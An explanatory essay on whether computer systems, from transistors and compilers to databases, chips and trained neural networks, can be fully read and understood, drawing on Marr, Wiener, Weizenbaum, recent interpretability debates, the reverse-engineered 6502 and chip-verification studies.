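# Can computer systems be fully read and understood? Chips, software, databases and neural networks

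## What would it mean to read a computer completely?

A digital computer stores numbers as patterns of high and low voltage and changes those patterns by following instructions. People designed its circuits and wrote its programs, and they left drawings, manuals and program text that describe both. Many people conclude that anyone willing to read can learn everything about a computer. Some researchers think the same reasoning applies to large neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators, and others disagree.

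A system is legible if a reader can obtain its complete description and explain its parts. Hidden structure is organisation that affects what a system does but is missing from every description of it. The claim is that computers are legible and have no hidden structure. Judging it first requires knowing what the descriptions are and who wrote them.

### One instruction, from the database to the transistor

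Suppose a bank wants to flag every account whose balance is below zero. The balances are stored in a database, whose designer has written a schema, a short text that declares the tables, the columns in each table and the type of data each column holds. The schema might include the line `balance INTEGER`, which means that the `balance` column holds whole numbers. Another column, `overdrawn`, holds a 1 or a 0.

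A programmer writes the rule as source code, the form of a program that people write and read: `overdrawn = (balance < 0);`. The line is stored in a text file, perhaps with a comment explaining why the bank wants the flag.

A processor cannot run that text. A compiler, a program written by other people, translates it into a binary, the machine instructions in numerical form. Computers commonly store a whole number as 32 binary digits, or bits, with the leftmost bit set to 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. A balance of −40 becomes 11111111 11111111 11111111 11011000. Instead of comparing the balance with zero, the compiler can therefore produce an instruction that shifts all 32 bits 31 places to the right and fills the gap with zeros. This leaves 31 zeros followed by the original leftmost bit, so the result is 1 for an overdrawn account and 0 for any other. On Intel and AMD processors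 this instruction takes three bytes, C1 E8 1F in base-16 notation. Nobody typed those bytes, and nothing in them corresponds to the "less than" sign in the source code.

The bytes' meaning comes from the instruction set, the list of operations that a family of processors accepts. Chip companies define it and publish it in manuals thousands of pages long. A reader can use the manual to find that C1 E8 means "shift this register right" and 1F is the number 31.

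Inside the processor, logic gates carry out the shift. A gate is a small circuit that takes one or more bits and puts out one bit. A shifter can consist of five rows of selectors, which move the number by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places. This instruction shifts the number by 31 places, the sum of all five, so it uses every row. Each selector passes on bit *a* or bit *b* according to a control bit *s*, by computing (*a* AND NOT *s*) OR (*b* AND *s*). Engineers usually write a hardware description, a program-like text that specifies the chip's behaviour, rather than draw the gates by hand. Software then generates the netlist, the full list of components and the connections between them. Both are computer files, which commercial makers usually keep private.

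The gates in turn consist of transistors, which act as electrical switches. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. In the usual technology it needs four transistors. Two in parallel connect the output to the supply voltage, and two in series connect it to ground. Designers draw each type of gate once, as a pattern of shapes in silicon and metal, and reuse the drawing from a library. The transistors depend on the physics of silicon, which nobody designed.

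So every layer has a description, and a person wrote either that description or the software that generated it. But no one person wrote all the descriptions, and a reader normally has only some of them.

### What a neural network adds

A neural network runs on these same layers, and the source code that defines one is ordinary and often short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code describes a large number of simple units. Each unit takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds the results and applies a fixed function *f*:

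y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* replaces any negative sum with zero. The numbers *w* and *b* are the weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The outputs *y* are activations, which the network computes afresh for every input. Programmers arrange the weights in grids called matrices, which is why Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, describes every network as a big stack of matrices.

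People choose the architecture, meaning how many units there are and how they connect. They also choose the training data and the objective, which for a language model is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They do not choose the weights. Those start out as random numbers, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. It measures the network's error *L* on some examples, calculates how *L* would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

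new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After very many repetitions the network performs the task, and it holds millions or billions of weights that no person picked. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has a slogan for this: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown."

If the bank replaced its one-line rule with a network that estimates which customers will be overdrawn next month, the schema, compiler, instruction set and transistors would stay the same. The rule would move from the source code to a file of weights. Anyone with access could open the file and read the exact value of every number, but would find no explanation of what the numbers mean. The philosopher Chirimuuta thinks it is wrong to call such networks literally black boxes, because their builders know a great deal about how they are put together.

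### Four things a reader might achieve

"Reading a computer completely" can mean at least four things: having its complete description, knowing what each part does, knowing the algorithm by which the parts together turn an input into an output, or being able to predict what the system will do in a given case. A reader of the overdraft flag achieves all four almost at once, which is perhaps why people so easily treat them as one.

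People can have a complete description of a neural network and still not understand how it works. Lillicrap and Kording observe that after training we have the full set of weights and elementary operations and can inspect any aspect of what the network computes, so in this sense the description is complete. Yet they write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers also know the learning rule and every training example, and still treats what it would mean to understand them as an open question. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical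 function, but that the formula alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. An explanation has to pick out the components that matter, show how they affect one another, and support claims about what would change if someone altered one of them.

Knowing the parts is not enough to understand the algorithm either. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations. Finding one is progress, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns of a gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation. In the bank's network, someone might find a unit that is active whenever a customer's salary arrives late, but still not know whether later units use that signal, or for what.

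A system can be unpredictable even when it is understood in every other way. The standard physical example is the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. A physics student can derive the pair of equations that govern its motion, but the motion is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position grows roughly exponentially. If the error grew tenfold every second, measuring the starting angles a million times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only six seconds.

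One might reply that a digital computer has no such measurement error, since its bits are exact. Here is a program for which that is true and which still defeats prediction. Start with *x* = 2. Replace *x* by the remainder of *x*² after division by a fixed number *N*, and do this a trillion times. If *N* is 77, the values run 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on in a loop of four, and anyone can work out that the trillionth replacement gives 9. Now let *N* be the product of two secret prime numbers of 300 digits each. The program is no longer in any way that matters, and a schoolchild could explain each step and the whole procedure. Yet without the two primes there is no known way to get the answer that is much faster than doing the trillion squarings. (Someone who has the primes can take a shortcut and finish in moments.)

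A reader can also predict what a system will do without knowing how it does it. Gyges gives the example of a chatbot that writes a poem in a requested metre. He can say that it wrote the poem because he asked for one, and that its training data contained poems, but he does not know how the matrices produce it. Anyone who uses such a system regularly can make successful predictions of this kind from experience, without having seen any of the code.

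### Marr's levels

The most widely used scheme for sorting such kinds of understanding comes from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, began with four levels: basic components such as transistors and neurons, mechanisms such as adders and memories, the algorithm, and the theory of the overall computation. His later book on vision used the three levels that people now cite. The top level is the task, which covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the algorithm and the representation, which is the form in which the system holds its information. The bottom level is the physical implementation.

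Marr's example is a cash register. At the top level, it does addition, and one can explain why it must. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr says these conditions define addition, and they do not depend on the machine. At the middle level, someone has to choose how to write numbers. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The overdraft flag takes only one instruction because of a similar choice, since the notation puts the sign in its own bit. At the bottom level, the same algorithm can run on very different hardware. Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a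 wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

Marr held that understanding a device completely requires understanding it at all three levels, and that the levels are only loosely connected. He compared relying on one level to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. In one respect this standard goes further than the four achievements, because it also requires knowing the device's purpose. The netlist shows how the processor shifts bits, but it contains nothing about why the bank draws the line at zero rather than at −50.

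The people who wrote a conventional program can usually describe it at all three levels. The people who trained a neural network can describe the bottom level in full and much of the top level, since they chose the objective. They did not write the middle level, so someone has to work it out, but that doesn't show it can't be done.

### Three meanings of "in principle"

People who claim that computers can be understood usually add "in principle", and the phrase covers at least three claims of very different strength.

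The weakest claim is that no unknown ingredient is present. A computer contains only transistors and voltages, and a network contains only multiplications and additions. A stronger claim is that an ideal reader, who has unlimited time and memory and never makes mistakes, could work out whatever there is to know from the description. The strongest is that a human team could do so, given enough time. The squaring program shows how much these claims differ. It plainly contains no unknown ingredient. An ideal reader could find the two primes, since *N* determines them, or could carry out the squarings. No human team knows a method that would find the primes of a number that long in a useful amount of time.

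In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and early researcher in artificial intelligence, described the same gap between the weak claim and the strong one. He wrote that a complex system is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that, given the parts and the laws of their interaction, it is "not a trivial matter" to infer the properties of the whole. He concluded that one can believe the parts determine everything and still study the whole on its own terms. Marr took much the same view of a gas in a bottle, which nobody describes with an equation for every particle.

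An ideal reader's success might not help anyone else. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a usable understanding, at least so far, has to be compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such short list is known for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. They leave open whether people will one day understand a network trained on a complex task, whether only a superhuman intelligence could, or whether nobody can. Gyges goes further and doubts that there is always something to understand. He argues that if a system is so well optimised that nothing in it is wasted, the only correct explanation of what it does may be as large as the system itself. An ideal reader could hold such an explanation in mind, but could not give us a shorter version.

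### The argument in numbered steps

With these distinctions in hand, the case for complete legibility can go into four lines:

1. People designed every component of the system.
2. Every component has documentation.
3. A whole that consists of documented parts has no hidden structure.
4. Therefore people can understand the whole.

The conclusion could mean twelve different things, because "understand" may stand for any of the four achievements and "can" for any of the three senses of "in principle". Some of these conclusions are close to trivial, such as the claim that a designed machine contains no unknown ingredient that would keep its description from being complete. Others are bold, such as the claim that a human team could predict everything a system will do. Establishing a modest conclusion does not establish a bold one, and much of the dispute between those who accept the argument and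 those who reject it depends on which conclusion each side has in mind.

Which premise is doubtful also depends on the system. For chips, it is the premise that every component has documentation. The hardware description records what engineers intended, and the netlist records what their software generated, but the manufactured chip may not match either.

With software, the main difficulty is in going from documented parts to the conclusion that the whole has no hidden structure. Even if the source code is complete and correct to the last character, there may be questions about the program's behaviour that no general method of reading can answer.

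A database makes the same step doubtful for another reason. A designer wrote the schema, but customers and clerks supplied the contents, one entry at a time. Each row may be readable while the rows together contain a pattern that nobody intended. For example, most of the bank's overdrawn accounts might belong to employees of a single firm that pays its wages late, and nothing in the schema would show this.

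For neural networks, the first problem is the claim that people designed every component. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) maintain in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that we know the mechanism of these systems "because we designed and built them". That is correct if the components are the units and the formula that each unit follows. If the individual weights count as components, the premise is false as stated, because gradient descent produced the weights. A defender can answer that a weight is only a setting on a part that people did design. But the argument then depends on the third premise, because a trained network differs from an untrained one with the same architecture only in those settings.

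## Who holds that a machine we built can hide nothing, and who disagrees?

The belief that people understand whatever they have made, which philosophers call maker's knowledge, is much older than the computer. Giambattista Vico, who taught rhetoric in Naples, gave it its best-known form in 1710, in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians*. He held that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people fully know only what they have made themselves. He argued that we can prove theorems in geometry because we make its points and lines, but cannot prove physics in the same way because God made nature.

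In his later *New Science*, Vico applied the idea to laws, customs and governments. He argued that people can understand these too, because people made them. But he also observed that human institutions often turned out quite differently from what anyone had intended. No founder had left a plan, so Vico had to piece his explanation together from myths, languages and Roman law.

Ada Lovelace made the classic remark about computers in 1843. Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never built, and Lovelace translated an article about it and added long notes of her own. In the last note she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People often cite this as a claim that computers cannot surprise us. She was mainly warning readers against exaggerated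 ideas of the machine's powers, and she went on to say that recasting formulas to suit the engine would throw new light on mathematics itself. The same note sets out, step by step, how the engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. One step in the printed table divides two quantities the wrong way round, so an engine that followed it exactly would have produced something Lovelace did not mean. (The mistake may have been the printer's.)

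Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. He explained that he either didn't calculate enough to know what to expect or calculated carelessly. In his view, people who think machines can't surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

Lovelace could have accepted all of this, since the surprising results still followed from Turing's orders. But later in the paper, Turing imagined a machine that learns. He wrote that its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet may still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

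### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Ten years later such a machine existed and played checkers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used it as his main example when he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how game-playing programs of this kind work. The programmer lists some measurable properties of a position, such as the number of pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. Each property gets a numerical weight:

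score = w₁ × (piece advantage) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

The program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score. A program that does only this plays rigidly, and an opponent can learn its habits. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews its past games, and looks for the weights that best separate its wins from its losses, then plays on with those weights. According to Wiener, 10 to 20 hours of this made the program clearly better at checkers than the person who wrote it, although it remained clumsy in the endgame.

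Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they can make. But he objected that working out how a machine is doing its task could take years or even generations, and the machine may finish long before then. He gave the example of a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch doesn't help the owner if he doesn't know when to press it, and Wiener compared him to a patient whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because his limbs send no information about their position.

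Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, disagreed in *Science* that September. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have, he says, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

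The weights were "derived" in the sense that they followed from the games and from Samuel's rule for adjusting them, but he did not choose them and could not have listed them beforehand. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, put the general view similarly: a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". But the theorems of geometry are also logical consequences of a page of axioms, and mathematicians took centuries to find them. Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine has a will of its own, but it does not answer Wiener's point about time, because Wiener had never claimed that the machine's conduct had no cause.

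Samuel had one advantage that later builders of learning machines lack. He had picked the properties himself, so every weight had a label, and he could look up how heavily the program weighted mobility, for example.

Neither man changed his mind, though their views were closer than they sounded. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that his followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

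### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a conclusion like Wiener's, but his argument didn't depend on machines that learn. The chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes the very large systems that governments and companies had come to rely on. Teams of programmers had put these together over many years, so haphazardly that Weizenbaum hesitated to use the word "designed". By the time such a system went into service, most of the original programmers had left, and no single person or small team could still understand its inner workings. He thought that people would therefore act on decisions whose criteria nobody knew, and that nobody would dare to change the system much, for fear of breaking it beyond repair.

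He made an exception for a few large programs that rested on a well-developed theory. He included DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, because chemists could already explain what it did and why.

People wrote every line of the programs that worried Weizenbaum, so his chapter is evidence that in practice people don't always understand the systems they build. It is weaker evidence that such systems can't be understood in principle, because each line presumably made sense to somebody once, and a patient enough team might have recovered the reasons.

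### "Because we designed and built them"

The present dispute is about neural networks. In a May 2026 preprint, Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who call networks black boxes are applying mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines whose mechanism we already know. They consider this "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They say we know a network's structure, because we designed and built it, and we know what the network is for. We also know which mathematical function it is supposed to approximate, the one that takes each input to its target output.

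Guest and colleagues do not think that unpredictable behaviour shows a system can't be understood. They say that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", will behave in ways that people can't predict or control, yet experts understand them. To explain why so many scientists say otherwise, they point out that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and argue that people have co-opted the word to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

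A column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, also criticized the computer scientist Matt Welsh for writing that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Some people hold the view that Guest and colleagues attack. Kutnyy argues in *The Boundaries of Cognitive Closure* that even the role of a single artificial neuron in a simple image classifier can be beyond our cognitive capabilities, and he uses this to support mysterianism about consciousness. But most people who say that we do not understand networks are making a more modest claim.

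### The chess engine

One of them is Alon Zakai, a Google software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, who writes online as kripken. He replied to the preprint in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. Zakai accepts nearly everything on the list. He agrees that people know a network's task and its arithmetic, which are Marr's top and bottom levels, but not the algorithm in between. He also agrees that one can understand a system without predicting everything it does, and that our ignorance of the algorithm is no reason to think a network might be conscious.

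His main example is a traditional chess engine, a program that people wrote. Suppose a player has bet money on beating it. He knows that the engine's task is to find winning moves, and he has the computer in front of him to use as he likes. Neither helps him win, unless he is willing to switch the computer off.

Knowing how the engine chooses its moves would help the player. It might look up positions in a stored list, or it might calculate ahead and score the positions it reaches, with perhaps 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. Both designs are chess engines and could run on the same processor, but they have different weaknesses. If the engine calculates only three moves ahead, the player can prepare a threat that takes four moves to appear. If it relies entirely on stored positions, he can play odd moves until the game reaches a position not on the list, and the engine will blunder.

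The player could search the source code to find out which design he faces. He could also test the engine, for instance with puzzles whose solutions are two, three, four and five moves long, and see where it starts to fail.

If the engine is replaced with a network that has learned from chess games, the player can still run the puzzles and study the weights, but he can't look up how far ahead it looks. Its builders chose the architecture and showed it the right answers, but they never specified whether it should memorise or calculate, or to what depth. No line in the code that defines the network sets the depth.

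One could object that search depth is only a detail, since we would normally say people understand chess engines without knowing the search depth of a particular one. Zakai grants that knowing the task and the implementation is already a fundamental kind of understanding, but he answers that details matter when something depends on them. For example, someone with diabetes who relies on an app to count carbohydrates needs to know whether its figures come from a database that experts maintain, and whether it allows for nutrients that interfere with one another.

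A harder problem for the example is its neat answer. "It looks three moves ahead" is a short fact that a player can use. A chess network might instead mix remembered patterns with some calculation, so that no single number describes what it does. Researchers could still measure its average depth on a set of puzzles, but the player might not be able to use that average to decide where to set a trap.

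### From one unit to many

Zakai also answers an argument he quotes from the full text of the preprint. Each unit in a network does much the same sum as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Statisticians understand logistic regression well. Guest and colleagues ask why, if we understand one unit, hundreds or thousands of them should be any different.

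Suppose the bank wants to flag joint accounts for which exactly one of the two holders has signed a form. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a holder who has signed and 0 for one who has not. A single unit that raises the flag whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero cannot do this. When neither holder has signed, the sum is *b*, and the unit must not raise the flag, so *b* must be zero or less. When one holder has signed, the unit must raise the flag, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then positive, and because *b* is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. But that is the sum when both holders have signed, so the unit wrongly flags the account.

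Two units are enough if a third step combines their results:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0 for no signatures, 1 for either signature alone, and 0 for both. So a group of units can follow a rule that no single unit can, and knowing how one unit works is not enough to know which rule the group follows.

The example shows that there is something further to work out, but not that large groups are hard to understand, because anyone can work out this rule in a minute. Zakai bases his claim about large groups on the mathematical result that networks that are big enough, and that run repeatedly on their own output, can carry out any algorithm that a computer can. He points out that this result concerns what networks could do, and that we do not know whether training ever finds more than a small part of that range.

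### Grown, not built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls our lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because someone programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with observing that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their developers are like a gardener who chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but does not decide where each leaf will go.

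Amodei's word "unprecedented" is probably too strong. Farmers bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. In 1976 Weizenbaum described software that nobody understood, and Samuel's program had found its own weights before that. Amodei himself lists, in a footnote, other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, economies and cellular automata (grids of cells that follow a simple fixed rule). It is easier to defend the narrower claim that nobody has ever known what most of the numbers in a modern network are for. People did once understand the systems Weizenbaum described, though that understanding was lost as they left, and in Samuel's program a person had at least chosen what each weight measured.

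Neural networks resemble plants in that nobody designed their details. However, engineers can record every step of the training that produced those details if they are willing to store it, whereas a gardener has no record of every drop of rain.

Guest and colleagues suspect that talk of mystery helps to sell AI, and Amodei does sell AI. But his essay says that opacity keeps it out of some markets, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Unlike a mysterian, he also thinks the problem can be solved, and would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose faults by looking inside even very advanced models.

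Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, uses the same image but makes the opposite forecast. He says in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that networks are "grown" and compares them to markets, which arise from what people do without anyone designing them. He notes that researchers can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision, but expects that people may never be able to explain one completely. Vico had studied the same kind of undesigned order in laws and governments, and concluded that people could understand it because they had made it.

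### How much depends on the word "understand"?

Much of the dispute disappears if one restates it without the word "understanding". Guest and colleagues, Zakai and Amodei would all agree that people know the arithmetic of a network and what they trained it to do, and that nobody can foresee everything it will do. Zakai thinks scientists use the word in several valid ways, and he doesn't think the preprint's definition is wrong.

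Some of the remaining disagreement comes from using "neural network" to mean both the code, which people designed, and the trained result, which is what Zakai means. Lillicrap and Kording consider the code far easier to understand than the trained result.

A factual disagreement remains about what training produces. Zakai quotes the preprint as calling networks "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide nothing but correlations. On that view, only the data a network has stored remains unknown, as with a database, and there is no further algorithm to discover. Zakai replies that a network has to compress what it stores and apply it to new cases, which requires a procedure that nobody chose. Researchers can investigate this. He points to studies which found that networks trained on records of chess games represent the board internally. That is hard to explain if the networks only store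 a list of games, although it does not show that they calculate ahead.

If a neural network does use an algorithm, people may or may not be able to understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* conjectures that they can when the network has learned to handle cases beyond its training examples, and calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The paper concedes that without this principle, explaining networks this way is intractable. Amodei is betting that something like it is true, and Ball is betting against it. Zakai sees no reason to think the mystery can't be solved, but says that much remains unknown.

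Even if the optimists are right, Wiener's objection about time still applies. Amodei expected the research to take five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

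## Can a modern chip be read, and does it do only what its design says?

Three people have read one processor, the MOS 6502, down to its last transistor. The chip dates from 1975 and ran early Apple and Atari computers. Its designers laid it out by hand on drafting boards and left no digital version. Programmers knew its instruction set well, but James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) write in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* that the components which carried out those instructions were unknown. Asking the designers was unlikely to help. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* quotes a remark that hardly anyone can recall the details of such work three decades later.

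So James and the Silvermans worked from the chip itself. They photographed its surface through a microscope, stripped it down to the silicon and photographed it again, taking about 200 pictures in all, according to the FAQ of their project, Visual6502. They then traced the outline of every shape in each layer, and a program used simple rules to turn the outlines into a netlist. For example, there is a transistor wherever a strip of the material used for control wires crosses a strip of conducting silicon. The netlist contains 3,510 transistors by Visual6502's count. The team made eight errors in tracing more than 20,000 components of all kinds, and corrected each one as they went. Photographing and tracing the chip took James six weeks of his spare time, but the simulator that runs the netlist took many more months.

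They had no original drawings to check their netlist against, so they had to judge it by what it did. They recovered a second chip, which had connected the processor to the television in the Atari 2600, and simulated the two together. Real Atari games ran on the simulation. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* concludes that the transistor map is probably very close to correct. (Neuroscientists have since used the simulated chip to test their own methods.)

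The netlist also explained behaviour that the manual left out. A 6502 instruction begins with one byte, which can take 256 values, and the manual defines only 151 of them. Programmers had found by experiment that many of the others did something, and NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* now lists all 256. Take three neighbouring bytes:

- 10100101 loads a number into register A.
- 10100110 loads a number into register X.
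- 10100111, which the manual omits, loads the same number into both.

To save transistors, the designers made the circuit that recognises instructions check only some of the bits. The last byte passes the checks for both loads, so the chip does both. Nobody planned that instruction, but anyone with the netlist, the list of transistors and their connections, can work out that it must exist. The netlist is not enough to predict what a few of the other unlisted bytes do. One of them makes two parts of the chip drive the same wires towards different voltages, and the result varies with temperature and from one 6502 to another.

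### From a line of text to silicon

Nobody could read a leading chip of 2026 this way. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, a processor for running AI models, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. That is about 96 million times as many as the 6502 has, and a reader who took one second over each would need more than 10,000 years. Rubin already runs at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

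That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because much of the chip repeats. Rubin contains 224 copies of a unit that NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, and someone who understood one copy would understand the rest. But if these units took up the whole chip, each would still have 1.5 billion transistors and take 47 years to read. An ordinary microscope couldn't show the smallest parts of such a chip, because they are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light and lie under many layers of wiring.

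NVIDIA's engineers don't need a microscope, because they have the design files. They don't read the netlist either. They write a hardware description, and a synthesis program turns it into gates. If the bank from the earlier example wanted its overdraft rule in hardware, an engineer could write this:

`assign overdrawn = (balance < 0);`

The synthesis program translates the comparison into logic, simplifies the logic, and then picks gates from the manufacturer's library. The leftmost bit of a balance shows whether the balance is negative, so the program can leave out every gate and run a single wire from that bit to the output. The resulting circuit is correct, but it contains nothing recognizable as a comparison.

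In a larger design, the program merges circuits that do the same job, removes gates whose output has no effect, and often eliminates the boundaries between blocks that engineers wrote separately. It also generates names for gates and wires. A typical line of the resulting netlist might be `NAND2 U48213 (.A(n1021), .B(n877), .Y(n1022));`, which means that NAND gate U48213 takes its inputs from wires n1021 and n877 and sends its output to wire n1022. A reader would learn very little about why the gates are there, even from billions of such lines.

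In the next step, layout, another program decides where each gate should go on the silicon, and a further one routes the wires between them. Engineers then check that signals will arrive in time and send the finished shapes to a factory, which prints them on silicon layer by layer. People look at pieces of the netlist, usually to trace a fault or make a late repair. To check the whole netlist, they rely on equivalence checking, in which software proves that it gives the same outputs as the hardware description for every possible input. Rubin's designers therefore know what they specified and have a proof that the gates implement it, but unlike the 6502's designers, they don't have to know where each transistor is.

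### What outsiders can't see

Customers get a chip's manual but not its hardware description or netlist, which are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Even the manual is incomplete. In 2017 the security researcher Christopher Domas tested processors by giving them one byte sequence after another and noting which they accepted. He found instructions in chips from Intel, AMD and VIA that no public manual listed. Some of these may well be deliberate, unlike the extra instructions on the 6502, but without the netlist a customer can't look up what they do.

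Many processors also contain microcode, small programs inside the chip that break complicated instructions into simpler steps. Manufacturers can change it after the sale, for example to work around a fault, and Intel encrypts the updates. A customer can therefore install an update that changes how the processor carries out an instruction without being able to read what has changed. Researchers have extracted and decoded the microcode of a few older models.

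These chips are still readable in principle, because their makers hold the design files. But the makers usually send those files to another company for manufacture, and then need to know whether the chip they get back matches the design they sent.

### Comparing a chip with its drawings

Endres Puschner, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and his colleagues tested how well people can answer that question. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes their 2023 study. They had the design files and manufactured versions of several chips, spanning four generations of technology from 90 to 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team member made 40 small changes to the design files instead. The others then looked for mismatches without knowing what had changed or where.

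They used chemical and mechanical methods to expose the lowest layers of the chips, which hold the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that carry out logical operations. They then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope, lined them up with the design files, and had an algorithm compare the two cell by cell. It found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The algorithm also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000.

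The false-alarm rate is low, but a chip has so many cells that someone would still have to check about 500 false alarms to confirm 37 real changes. Rubin is made on a much finer process than 28 nanometres, and it's hard to say how well the method would work there, though the team thinks a cleaner room and better microscopes would help. Stripping a chip also destroys it, so the result applies only to the chip examined, and buyers have to assume that others from the same batch match it.

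The algorithm did not need information about what any cell was for. It could confirm that the factory had built what the files described, but it could not detect a mistake or an unwanted function in the files themselves, because the chip would match them.

### Checking the design

Engineers look for mistakes in the files both before and after manufacture, a process called verification. Before manufacture, they simulate the design in software, or load it onto special hardware that imitates it at higher speed, and compare the results with the specification. They also use formal verification for some parts. Once the first chips come back from the factory, they run test programs on them, measure speeds and voltages, and look for chips that fail.

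Testing can cover only a tiny share of what a chip might have to do. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Siemens (2026), which sells verification tools, announced in April that it and NVIDIA had captured trillions of cycles of a design's operation within days, before any chips were made. That is a lot for simulation, but a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes a trillion in just over eight minutes. A proof covers every input at once, which makes it the better tool for an adder. However, it can only show that the design meets its specification, which people write and can get wrong.

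A chip achieves "first-silicon success" if the first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026), 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips reported this, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022.

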